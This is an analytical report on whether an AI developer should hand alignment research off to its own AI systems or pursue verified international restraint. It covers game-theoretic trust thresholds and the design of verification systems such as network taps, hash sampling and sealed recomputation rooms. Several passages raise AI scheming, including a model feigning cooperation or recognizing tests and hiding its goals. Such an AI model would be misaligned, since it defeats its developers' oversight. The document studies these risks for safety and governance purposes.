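# Trust among rivals as a cost of using AI to restrain AI development

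## The two plans and the parties who must accept each

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people give them, including when nobody is checking. Many researchers in the field worry that developers will build systems too capable to control before that effort succeeds. Competition adds to this worry because a company that slows down to study safety may fall behind one that does not.

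AI systems now do much of the work of AI development. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Developers can also use this labor for safety. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists many ways to do so, two of which directly concern the race. AI systems could carry out alignment research in place of scarce human researchers. They could also help slow the race by building better technology for monitoring AI projects, inspecting them without exposing their secrets, and enforcing limits on them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build such tools in case they become necessary (Fortune, 2026).

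A developer could pursue both plans at once, since slowing down gives more time for alignment research. However, the plans need agreement from different parties.

### What company X does under each plan

Suppose company X leads company Y by a few months, and their home governments are adversaries. X's newest AI systems can do most of what its researchers do. X's managers fear that models two generations from now could escape their control, but also that Y will pass them if they stop.

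X could choose an alignment handoff, which means letting its AI systems do alignment research with little human checking. This would probably happen in stages. At first, researchers would assign experiments to the AI systems and read the results closely. Later, the systems would choose, run and interpret the experiments, and the researchers would read summaries. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the complete version, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival projects, and make the strategic decisions. If the systems turned out to have bad goals at that point, X would have no reliable way to stop them.

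The plan rests on the hope that the first AI systems need only be good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser. Redwood Research tentatively guesses that, given a good start, the AI systems would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month of lead. This estimate doesn't cover whether X can get that good start, and the essay mostly sets aside scheming, the danger that an AI feigns cooperation while pursuing its own goals.

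Handoff comes in degrees. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing off trust, where the AI systems could do serious damage if they chose to, from handing off decisions, where a person may still sign but in practice approves whatever the AI recommends. A programmer who ships AI-written code without reading it has already handed off a little trust, since the AI could have planted a security hole. One commenter on the draft objected that the idea is hard to define, because a company's employees could also wreck it by acting together, yet few people would say that its shareholders have handed off trust. The objection has some force, so it is more useful to ask how much checking the party handing off still does than whether a handoff has happened.

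X's other choice is a restraint tool. This is a system, often built or run with AI labor, that helps parties agree on, check or enforce a limit on AI development. X's AI systems might design the monitoring equipment and write its software, which X can do alone. Then X and Y, or their governments, have to agree on the limit, for instance that neither trains a model above a certain size. Each has to let the tool into its data centers, and each receives findings about the other. If the tool finds a breach, both must treat the finding as grounds for action. If the agreement also provides for green-lighting, which is permission to take the next step in development once it is judged safe, each must let the other go ahead when it meets the standard. In this report, acceptance means a party's willingness to be bound by a tool's findings and to let the tool operate on the party's premises.

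The two plans can overlap. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems, once in charge, might choose to slow down, and that they would probably be better than people at negotiating and at building the technology for coordination. But Y would still have to decide whether to let in a tool that X's AI had designed.

### What each party has to believe

X's handoff depends almost entirely on the belief that its AI's motives are sound. For Redwood Research, this means that the AI systems must not scheme, must try their best on open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check, and must have good judgment in areas where mistakes take a long time to show. Whether a restraint tool needs the same belief depends on what the AI does in it. If people can check every line of the software that an AI wrote, trust in the AI's motives matters little. But if an AI system inspects Y's code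 and reports only agreed conclusions to X, both sides have to believe that it is not serving the other side or itself.

A restraint tool also has to measure correctly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split this into two problems, confirming that the computing a party declares matches its description and confirming that the party has no undeclared large-scale computing. Sampling can be effective for the first problem. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would give a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreports one record in a thousand. This calculation doesn't cover a second data center that keeps no records, so if X suspects that Y has one, a clean report on the first will not reassure X.

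The party under inspection worries instead that the tool will leak its secrets. X's lead consists of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, and whoever takes them closes the gap without doing the research. Cankaya and colleagues address both worries in their design requirements. The inspected company must not be able to hide significant information in the traffic that the device monitors, and the inspecting party must not be able to use the device to extract the company's proprietary information.

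Even a tool that leaks nothing could do harm if its supplier can use it as a weapon. Suppose X's side built the equipment, and it can shut down a cluster of chips when it detects a violation. Y has to ask whether X's government could trigger the same shutdown during a crisis, without any violation. Baker and colleagues advise caution with monitoring devices that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for checks built into chips.

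Finally, each party has to believe that the same limits bind the other side. Asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. Cankaya and colleagues quote the exchange as a sign of how contested one-sided restraint is. In a later essay in his series, which he writes in a personal capacity, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, uses invented numbers to show how much this belief can affect a country's choice. In his example, a country sees a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects the rival to rush, it does better to rush too, since that lowers the risk and leaves it in charge if things go well. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and holding back can easily be the better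 choice.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt: each side prefers to cooperate if the other will. Axios described rival AI companies as being in the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing no matter what the other does. Expecting the other side to hold back would then change nothing unless something also penalized racing. Which game describes X and Y depends on how dangerous each thinks the technology is, because a party that sees no danger will race whatever the other does.

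The table sets out whose belief each plan needs before it can go ahead.

| Belief | Alignment handoff | Restraint tool |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's motives are sound | X | X, Y and both governments if an AI runs the tool; less so if people can check the AI's work |
| The tool measures correctly | Nobody, as there is no tool | X, Y and both governments |
| The tool does not leak secrets | Nobody | Each company about its own secrets, and its government |
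| The supplier cannot use the tool as a weapon | Nobody | Whichever side did not supply it |
| The same limits bind the other side | Nobody | X, Y and both governments |

Y and both governments would suffer if X misjudged its AI. X's own government could forbid the handoff, but unless it does, X can begin without asking anyone.

### Who has to accept the restraint

The right-hand column of the table describes restraint between adversaries, where the demands are heaviest. Other forms of restraint ask for much less.

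A single developer can slow down by itself. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a company uses its head start to spend time on safety without falling behind, and "dropping out of the race" when it stops even though others will pass it. Neither needs a tool or anyone's consent. But a company can burn a lead only while it has one, and a company that drops out can do little about the risks the remaining racers create, beyond giving away its safety research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and takes about 12 months to catch a leader that halts. The follower gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of any real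 company's or country's position. They suggest that if X leads by a few months, it might be able to pause for several months or a year before Y catches up.

Restraint among companies under one government comes next in difficulty. If X's closest competitor were in the same country, the government could require both to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next model is safe to build, and could refuse permission until the case was good enough. The companies would have to trust a regulator, as aircraft and drug makers already do, but they would not have to trust each other or share secrets with each other. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this route, though still fairly pessimistic about it.

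He thinks the optimism may extend to close allies. Allied states have no common government to issue the rules, so each has to accept the arrangement, but a leak to an ally does less harm than a leak to an enemy, and an ally has fewer reasons to cheat. Policy proposals already treat allies and rivals separately. The think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. It separately recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

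X and Y are adversary states, the hardest case. No authority can compel either government to comply, and each has reason to suspect the other of running a secret project. Such a project would gain from every secret that leaked through the tool. It could also gain from research that needs few chips and is therefore hard to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He expects a pause to slow the rate, while automated research could speed it up. An independent evaluator, the natural solution inside one country, is much harder to staff when each side suspects the inspectors of working for the other.

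One government can also try to restrain another without its consent, by cutting off its supply of advanced chips or sabotaging its projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if export controls and strong security preserved the US lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic rules alone, at least for a while. This approach spares X's government from having to win Y's acceptance, but it leaves Y's government with strong reason to resist. Carlsmith warns that the more a regime relies on attacks, whether by hacking or by force, the greater the risk of war.

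### Verification

A voluntary agreement between adversaries has to work without goodwill, so it relies on verification. Verification is any process that gives one party evidence that another is keeping to an agreement, usually by catching breaches. Cankaya and colleagues call the party being examined the prover and the party examining it the verifier; in a deal between X and Y, each would be both. Methods include inspectors who count chips, devices that record a data center's traffic, and protection for whistleblowers. Without such evidence, each government would have to accept a possible strategic disadvantage on the other's word, even though the other could gain a great deal by secretly breaking the agreement. Baker and colleagues conclude that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier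 AI Research*, also assumes low trust and catalogs 28 possible ways to check limits on research, some of which are not ready for use.

Inside one country, much of this is ordinary law enforcement, because a government can get a search warrant and prosecute a company that lies to it. But it has no such powers in a hostile country, where its inspectors see only what the other government has agreed to show. *How to Catch a GPU (2026)*, a survey of ways to detect and stop forbidden AI development, leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home, even assuming that the survey's technical problems have been solved.

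## The case that rivals' acceptance is harder to win than trust in an AI

AI labor could make restraint tools cheap to build without making rivals more willing to accept them. On this view, X should expect to trust its own AI before it wins Y's consent. X can run its AI through thousands of staged situations, look for signs of deception in its internal workings, and retrain it if something looks wrong. It can't do any of this to Y or to Y's government, whose officials choose what X sees of them.

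Plan A illustrates the gap between building a tool and getting rivals to use it. Under this proposal, each country would regulate its own AI companies while the others verified the results. In their summary of a podcast episode about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Yet the people who proposed it give the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Governments might reject it for many reasons, including that they see no danger, but the price of the equipment is unlikely to be one of them.

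Carlsmith gives a general reason to expect this, calling restraint "an especially political problem" compared with alignment research because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. This plausibly makes restraint harder to speed up with large amounts of AI labor. If X runs a thousand more AI researchers, it can do many more alignment experiments, but a thousand more AI diplomats would still need the same few officials to agree.

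AI labor might still help with the politics. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests that automated negotiation could help companies and countries find and commit to deals that suit both sides. Better forecasts of AI risk could also change what officials want. But Y would have the same doubts about an AI negotiator that X built as about an AI inspector from X.

### What the building cost leaves out

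Negotiation takes time that X may not have. X leads by only a few months. If it keeps developing its AI during the talks, the danger it wants to avoid may arise before the two sides reach a deal. If it pauses, it may use up its lead before Y has promised anything. AI systems can draft an agreement overnight, but ministries, militaries and legislatures have to study and debate it, and arms control treaties have usually taken years.

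Inspection also exposes secrets, and simpler methods tend to expose more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that US and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. This needs no new technology, but it would let auditors from a competing country see each company's internal records.

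The leader also has to give up something that the follower does not. Carlsmith says that an agreement could in principle keep everyone in their current positions. In practice, he would not be surprised if democratic countries lost some or all of their lead through restraint, because rivals would have time to catch up and might learn the democracies' methods.

Rivals may also distrust whoever proposes the tool. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would need several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Quartz (2026) reports that the company did not call for any one company to pause immediately on its own, on the grounds that this would only change who leads. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai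 takes the proposal to imply that both the United States and China would have to join, but also discusses it as part of Anthropic's long-term positioning and its effort to build a story about AI safety. This one commentary doesn't establish the Chinese government's view, but it shows how easily a safety proposal from a leading company can look like a competitor's strategy.

Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so companies that want to pause together may also need their government's permission first.

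Finally, rivals would have to accept the arrangement more than once. Carlsmith thinks a workable agreement would apply safety standards at each new level of AI development, instead of imposing a single pause and then lifting it. At each stage, a new president or party leadership could decide to leave.

### The missing neutral evaluator

These difficulties are greatest when the agreement provides for green-lighting. Within one country, a regulator that builds no AI can judge the companies' safety cases. The safety cases may contain a company's most valuable methods, but the regulator can hire neutral staff and punish leaks. Many companies might welcome such a regulator. Fortune reports that AI companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once and a way to verify that a slowdown is real.

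Neutral staff are much harder to find when the parties are adversaries. Suppose X and Y are AI developers in rival countries. X's government wants X to train its next model, and an international body has to approve. To judge whether the model will be safe, the body's experts need to know how X trains and controls its models and what data it uses. If some of the experts come from Y's country, or might secretly work for it, X's government will assume that this information reaches Y at once. Y's government will likewise assume that Y's safety cases reach X.

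Such a leak would also weaken the agreement, because it would speed up any hidden project and so shorten the time everyone else can safely pause. Reviewing safety cases carefully could therefore leave less time to make AI safe.

Carlsmith considers several ways around the problem and finds a drawback in each. The countries could share their methods openly, but the leader would then have to give up its advantage in algorithms, even if the agreement later collapsed. He expects national security officials to resist this strongly. The countries could instead agree to stop with no provision for starting again, so nobody would need to read a safety case. He thinks this would waste much of the value of stopping, and that governments are less likely to adopt a plan with no way forward. He concedes that this last point isn't obvious, since "shut it all down" is simpler and may be closer to what many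 supporters of restraint want. One country or coalition could also impose limits on its adversaries without giving them a say in its own decisions to proceed. That avoids most of the problem, but it concentrates power in whoever imposes the limits.

He leaves open some intermediate options, such as more neutral evaluators or AI systems that help with evaluation. Both sides would need to trust an AI evaluator's motives, so X would then have to win Y's acceptance as well as trust in an AI.

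The evaluator problem does not affect every kind of restraint. An inspector who counts chips or measures the size of a training run can learn much less about X's methods than one who judges a safety case. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith does not think restraint is hopeless, and he supports serious effort on it, including on its most ambitious and cooperative forms. His current guess is that a large coalition could limit computing power well enough to give its members reasonable confidence, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. He thinks those years would be the most valuable for alignment research. He is doubtful about much longer pauses, mainly because research on algorithms is so hard to monitor.

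### How sure a party has to be

Even a party that likes the terms has to judge whether the other side will keep to them. In Carlsmith's stag-hunt example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The example doesn't settle how sure the country must be of its rival before holding back makes sense, because that depends on how much it values each outcome.

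The following values are illustrative assumptions that Carlsmith does not make. Suppose the country values a world that it leads at 1, a world that its rival leads at 0.3, a world that they share at 0.7, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even chance of building first. Multiplying the value of each world by the chance of surviving to see it gives these results for the country:

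| | Rival restrains | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | average of 0.50 and 0.12 = 0.31 |

The country gains 0.13 by restraining if its rival also restrains, but loses 0.19 by restraining if the rival rushes. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraining is the better choice when 0.13p is greater than 0.19(1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.19/0.32, or about 59%. So a country that thought its rival equally likely to restrain or rush would rush, even though it would much prefer that neither did.

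A good tool greatly reduces how sure the country must be that its rival will also restrain itself. Suppose the tool catches a cheating rival 80% of the time, early enough for the country to resume racing without loss. If the country restrains itself while the rival rushes, it then loses 0.19 in only one case out of five, or 0.038 on average. It therefore needs to be only 0.038/0.168, or about 23%, sure of its rival's restraint.

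This assumes the country trusts the tool. If it thinks the tool is only 25% likely to be honest, and that a dishonest tool would catch nothing, it expects to catch a cheating rival only 20% of the time. The average loss rises to 0.152, and the country has to be about 54% sure of its rival, which is almost as sure as it would have to be with no tool at all.

In this example, using AI labor to make the tool more accurate would lower the threshold much less than getting the other country to trust it. If X's AI systems improved the tool until it caught every breach, but the other country still gave it a 25% chance of being honest, the threshold would fall only from 54% to 52%. If that country instead gave it a 75% chance of being honest, and the catch rate stayed at 80%, the threshold would fall to 37%.

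The leader has to be more confident that its rival will hold back. If it would win a race 75% of the time, racing against a racing rival is worth 0.405 to it instead of 0.31, and without a tool it has to be about 69% sure that the rival will hold back. A fully trusted tool with an 80% catch rate lowers this threshold to 30%. But if inspections leaked so much that the leader could resume the race only at even odds, the threshold would be 51%. The leak benefits a follower that views the risks and outcomes in the same way. If inspection raised the follower's chance of winning from 25% to 50%, it would do better to accept the tool even if it were certain that the leader would cheat. The leader could therefore infer little about the follower's intentions from its eagerness to sign.

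The calculation may be too pessimistic in counting only the protection that the tool gives the country. If the tool is as likely to expose the country's own cheating as the rival's, and the rival would respond by racing, cheating becomes less attractive. For evenly matched racers and a fully trusted tool that catches 80% of breaches, this lowers the threshold from 23% to about 12%.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much each side thinks it would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the same kind of game a trust dilemma. As the text describes it, each state gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will restrain. The threshold is lower than in the example above because mutual restraint is worth five times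 as much as racing alone, rather than about a quarter more. Katzke and Futerman justify this ratio by arguing that even the winner of a race would risk a great-power war, loss of control of the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

A government might disagree. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the state holds back. If the state regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will go ahead. In the example above, lowering the value of a world led by the rival from 0.3 to 0 raises the threshold without a tool from 59% to about 66%.

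Some evidence suggests that doubts about rivals matter in practice. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Lawfare's explanation is that no company could be confident the others would follow. That is probably part of the reason, but some companies may also have seen too little danger to want a pause on any terms. We can't tell from the letter's failure how much each reason mattered, and a better tool would help only with doubts about rivals.

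### How acceptance compounds

Each party faces its own version of this choice, and a restraint tool can fail if any of them refuses. Suppose X, Y and both governments each have an independent 80% chance of accepting. The chance that all four accept is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Requiring repeated approval lowers the odds further. If two governments each have an independent 90% chance of renewing an agreement at each of three stages, the chance that both renew every time is about 53%. By contrast, X's handoff needs only X to decide and its government not to object.

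These figures assume that the parties decide independently, but their decisions would probably be linked. If each of the four parties is 80% likely to accept, the chance that all accept could be as high as 80%, if the same events persuade everyone, or as low as 20%, if whatever attracts one party repels another. AI Frontiers expects the United States and China to come under pressure at the same time, since mass unemployment, terrorism or rogue AI systems would cause turmoil in both countries wherever they began. One side's acceptance can also make the other's more likely. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state could credibly commit to restraint on condition that its rival does the same, which in their model is enough to bring the rival in. But Carlsmith warns that a country makes cheating more likely on both sides when it announces that its rival will surely cheat.

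But some disagreements would push the odds toward 20%. X's government might accept a tool only if its own engineers had designed the shutdown mechanism, and Y's government might refuse it for that reason.

Not every party needs to consent separately. A government can order its companies to admit inspectors, just as it orders banks to admit auditors. An agreement might then need only the United States and China to accept. If each had an 80% chance of accepting and their decisions were independent, the chance of both accepting would be 64%. Companies could still lobby against the deal or delay complying, but they would have no formal veto. However, Plan A would include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. Some are close allies of the United States and might follow its lead, but others might bargain for something in return.

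Side payments could bring in a reluctant party. In the example above, a country with no tool has to be 59% sure of its rival. If the rival offered it trade benefits or a larger share of the gains from AI, it might value the shared world at about 0.77 instead of 0.7, and the threshold would fall to 50%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. The United States would give up less than in a deal between equals, but China would have to believe that a dominant United States would keep its promise. A payment in advance avoids this problem, though the recipient could take it and then cheat. A payment may also not be enough if the real dispute is over who ends up more powerful.

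Threats similarly make refusal less attractive. AI Frontiers notes that either country could slow the other with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Carlsmith accepts that real agreements would combine rewards and threats, even though threats add to the risk of war.

AI Frontiers also disputes how much harm exposing secrets would do. Employees move between companies, publish research and share findings internally, and governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. If Y can already obtain most of X's methods, letting in Y's inspectors gives away little more. Katzke and Futerman likewise point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The argument is strong while security at AI companies remains weak. However, X's government may believe that it can improve security, in which case admitting inspectors would guarantee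 Y access to secrets that X might otherwise have protected. The officials who must be persuaded are also responsible for preventing leaks. AI Frontiers concludes that a slowdown needs no new technology, only political will, and so agrees with Carlsmith about where the difficulty lies.

X may find it easier to become confident in its AI than to persuade Y, but that confidence could be mistaken. An AI that was hiding its goals might pass X's tests, and X would go ahead with the handoff. If Y refuses a tool, X at least finds out before relying on it. Redwood Research thinks that fully deferring to AI systems in a rush may be the best strategy available to a developer that can't gain more time, but that doing so poses huge risks and more time for safety work would be highly preferable. Restraint is meant to gain that time, so the difficulty of winning Y's acceptance makes a handoff more likely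 without making it any safer.

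## The case that checking can replace trust between rivals

In the example above, a country that gave the restraint tool only a 25% chance of being honest gained almost nothing from it, and making the tool more accurate hardly helped. X could try to persuade Y that its tool is honest. It could also propose a design in which neither side has to trust the other's equipment. Each side would supply its own devices and check the other's through parts simple enough for both to inspect, such as strands of glass. X and Y could then make a deal even if each assumed the other would cheat if it could get away with it.

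Such a design would also make AI labor more useful. Y has good reason to refuse a device that X's AI built, but much less reason to refuse a published design that Y can use to build its own half.

Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* makes the strong claim that unilaterally trusted devices, which only the party that supplied them needs to trust, are enough for checking. Rivals would then need to share only a trust in physics and basic cryptography. A mutually trusted device, by contrast, is one that both prover and verifier believe is honest and leaks nothing. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build shared electronics for nuclear treaties and never got beyond extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a factory can hide a flaw in a chip that even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss.

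If Y doubts a calculation, it can repeat it on its own computer and compare the answers. Nobody can check an AI's motives this way, because there is no equivalent way to find out what the AI would do once it no longer expected a test. An AI that passes all of X's tests may be sound, or it may have recognized them as tests. X can check some of the AI's work directly, such as a mathematical proof, but not the open-ended tasks that a handoff would include. X can't learn Y's motives by repeating Y's calculations either, but an agreement only has to limit what Y does.

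### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya and colleagues designed the monitoring device at the center of this approach. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* fits it into a complete system for checking AI data centers. If Y's government were checking X under a two-way deal, X's government would run the same system at Y's data centers.

The system starts with a secure perimeter. Every cable between X's AI servers and the outside world passes through a monitoring device called a network tap. Both sides need to be confident that no data can get in or out another way, and only physical security can give them that confidence. Cankaya calls for continuous monitoring of the area around the building, everyone who enters and the devices they touch, and radio signals and sound from the servers. Y would install the sensors, and X would have to be sure that the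 sensors could send Y nothing except an alarm.

Passive optical splitters copy the light signals that carry the data. The simplest kind is two glass fibers fused so that some of the light in one passes into the other. The splitter has no electronics or software, so X and Y need only believe that it is a piece of glass, which either can check under a microscope. If a thorough inspection would destroy it, they can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

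Y's processor in the tap then computes a hash of each batch of traffic. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. The same data always produce the same hash, a tiny change produces a different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. Y supplies this processor because Y has to trust it. X does not trust it and has to check that it sends Y only hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fiber gives X a copy of every message. X computes the same hashes on its own machines, from its own record of the traffic, so any extra information in a message would show up as a mismatch.

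X might still worry that Y's processor could signal through the way it sends the hashes, for instance through their timing, so X's equipment receives the hashes and forwards them on its own schedule. Y then has to worry that X altered them on the way, so another splitter returns a copy to Y's processor for comparison.

The tap also overwrites certain fields in X's traffic with random numbers so that X can't hide messages there. Whoever chose the numbers could exploit them, so the two sides produce them together. Each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. After exchanging hashes, they reveal the numbers, and the tap combines them. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so each only needs to believe that its own number was random.

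The tap signs each hash, which shows that this particular device produced it, and both sides store the signed hashes. Cryptographers call such a record a commitment, because X can no longer change its account of the traffic without Y noticing. X keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to regenerate them, and labels each stretch of traffic in a manifest, for example as a reply to a customer. Y has to believe that X can't find different data with the same hash, and X has to believe that Y can't recover the data from the hash. Internet security already depends on mathematics of this kind.

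At any later time, Y can pick some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. Y has to believe that X could not have predicted the choice. The request travels over a one-way link, which X can watch to confirm that nothing comes back along it. If X can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. Y can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate detection methods that don't exist yet.

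X keeps the data from Y by sending them to a sealed room inside X's own data center, which contains at least three sets of computers. X, Y and a third party each trust one set, and the sets come from different supply chains. Each set receives the same data, confirms that they match the hashes, and repeats the calculation that X claims to have done. The heavy computation runs on ordinary AI chips that nobody has to trust. These chips receive the inputs but not the answer that X reported, so a sabotaged chip would lack the information needed to fake a match. A much simpler computer, which its owner trusts, compares the answers.

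This step requires the most trust from X, which has to believe that the room is sealed. Y's programmable machines will work directly on X's model weights, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might hold as few as three racks of servers, so X could guard it much more closely than a whole data center.

The repeated calculation also has to match the original exactly. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests a chip processes together. X would have to log these details along with its software versions and the model weights. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding for one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, but calls the software a proof of concept and has not made it efficient.

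Finally, the computers compare their results. If the results match, a message leaves the room in a format that X and Y agreed on in advance, usually just the hashes that Y asked about. If the computers find a violation, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Both sides receive the same message, so X can confirm that it contains nothing else. If the results differ, no message leaves and an investigation begins. Y's machine could cause a mismatch on purpose to send a signal, so X and Y must agree on how many faults to tolerate.

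Physics and cryptography can therefore replace much of the trust between rivals, but not all of it. X and Y still have to accept each other's guards and inspectors, and Cankaya lists how to securely install and power the taps and the sealed room as open problems. Each side also needs its own trusted computers, and Cankaya's rule is that a party should never trust a chip made outside its own country. A state with no chip industry would struggle to follow that rule, although the simple circuits in a tap don't need the most advanced factories.

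### How much a sample can prove

Y can't recheck everything X does, so it checks n of X's records at random. If a share p of the records breaks the rules, each check has a 1 − p chance of finding a compliant record, so the chance that all n come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Y sets this equal to 0.05 to find the largest share that would still have a 5% chance of escaping detection. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

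If n random checks find no violations, Y can be 95% confident that under 3/n of X's traffic breaks the rules, meaning that a share of 3/n or more would produce a clean result at most one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that X is honest, which also depends on what Y knew about X beforehand. Cankaya bases his sampling figures on the same formula.

The rule doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the number of checks needed doesn't rise as data centers grow. But more forbidden computing could escape notice in a larger data center. After 300 clean checks, violations could still make up 1% of the traffic. If every record represents the same amount of computing, that 1% would equal the work of 1,000 chips in a 100,000-chip cluster.

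| Clean checks | Violating share that Y can rule out | Equivalent in a 100,000-chip cluster | Equivalent in a million-chip fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% or more | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
| 3,000 | 0.1% or more | 100 chips | 1,000 chips |
| 30,000 | 0.01% or more | 10 chips | 100 chips |

A thousand chips would not be enough to match a leading developer quickly. Meta ran one 54-day stretch of training for its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and 1,000 of the same chips would need almost two and a half years for that work. But better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, then two years from now 1,000 chips could do what takes 8,000 today.

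Y can narrow the gap by repeating the audit. If X broke the rules on 1% of its traffic every day and Y made 300 checks a day, X would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection on the first day and about a 0.25% chance of escaping it through the second. A month of 9,000 checks that found no violations would limit the average share of X's traffic that broke the rules to about 0.033%, equivalent to 33 chips for the whole month or 1,000 chips for one day.

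This favors Y, which needs only one successful check to catch a party that tries to cheat secretly. Cankaya takes from cryptography the idea that such a party will hold back when the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. The sampling provides only the chance of detection, so governments would have to make sure that getting caught had serious consequences.

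The 3/n rule also assumes that a check always detects a violation when it examines one. If it detected only half of them, Y could rule out only shares above 6/n. Checks can also raise false alarms. With 10,000 checks a day and one false alarm in every 10,000, Y would average one a day. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, and that the result doesn't show which. If Y treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it excused them all, a cheater could pass off violations as malfunctions. He wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate, but doesn't specify a procedure.

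### Other ways to check

Network taps monitor a data center from outside its chips, but chip makers could also build checks into the chips themselves. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties agree on the code to run and see the result without seeing each other's data. In a 2025 University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it possible to roll out checks based on this feature rapidly for an important part of the world's AI computing.

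Adding new functions to chips would take longer, because designers such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part and the new chips would need several years to become a meaningful share of those in use. Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer, since nobody can examine an entire finished advanced chip without destroying it. The dispute over Nvidia's chips in China suggests that this trust would be hard to establish.

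Built-in functions could also help governments keep track of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a chip proves its location by how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, which someone with physical access to the chip might extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

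A different approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. X could prove that an approved model produced a certain answer without showing anyone the model, so Y's machines would never handle X's secrets. Cankaya treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed room if they become cheap enough.

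Proofs may already take little enough computation to be useful for checking inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Researchers have proved a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in about 13 minutes on one chip. From this, Cankaya calculates that a fleet of 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, they would rule out a violating share above 0.028%. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much computation per proof, but this is less certain because it extends a trend from much smaller models.

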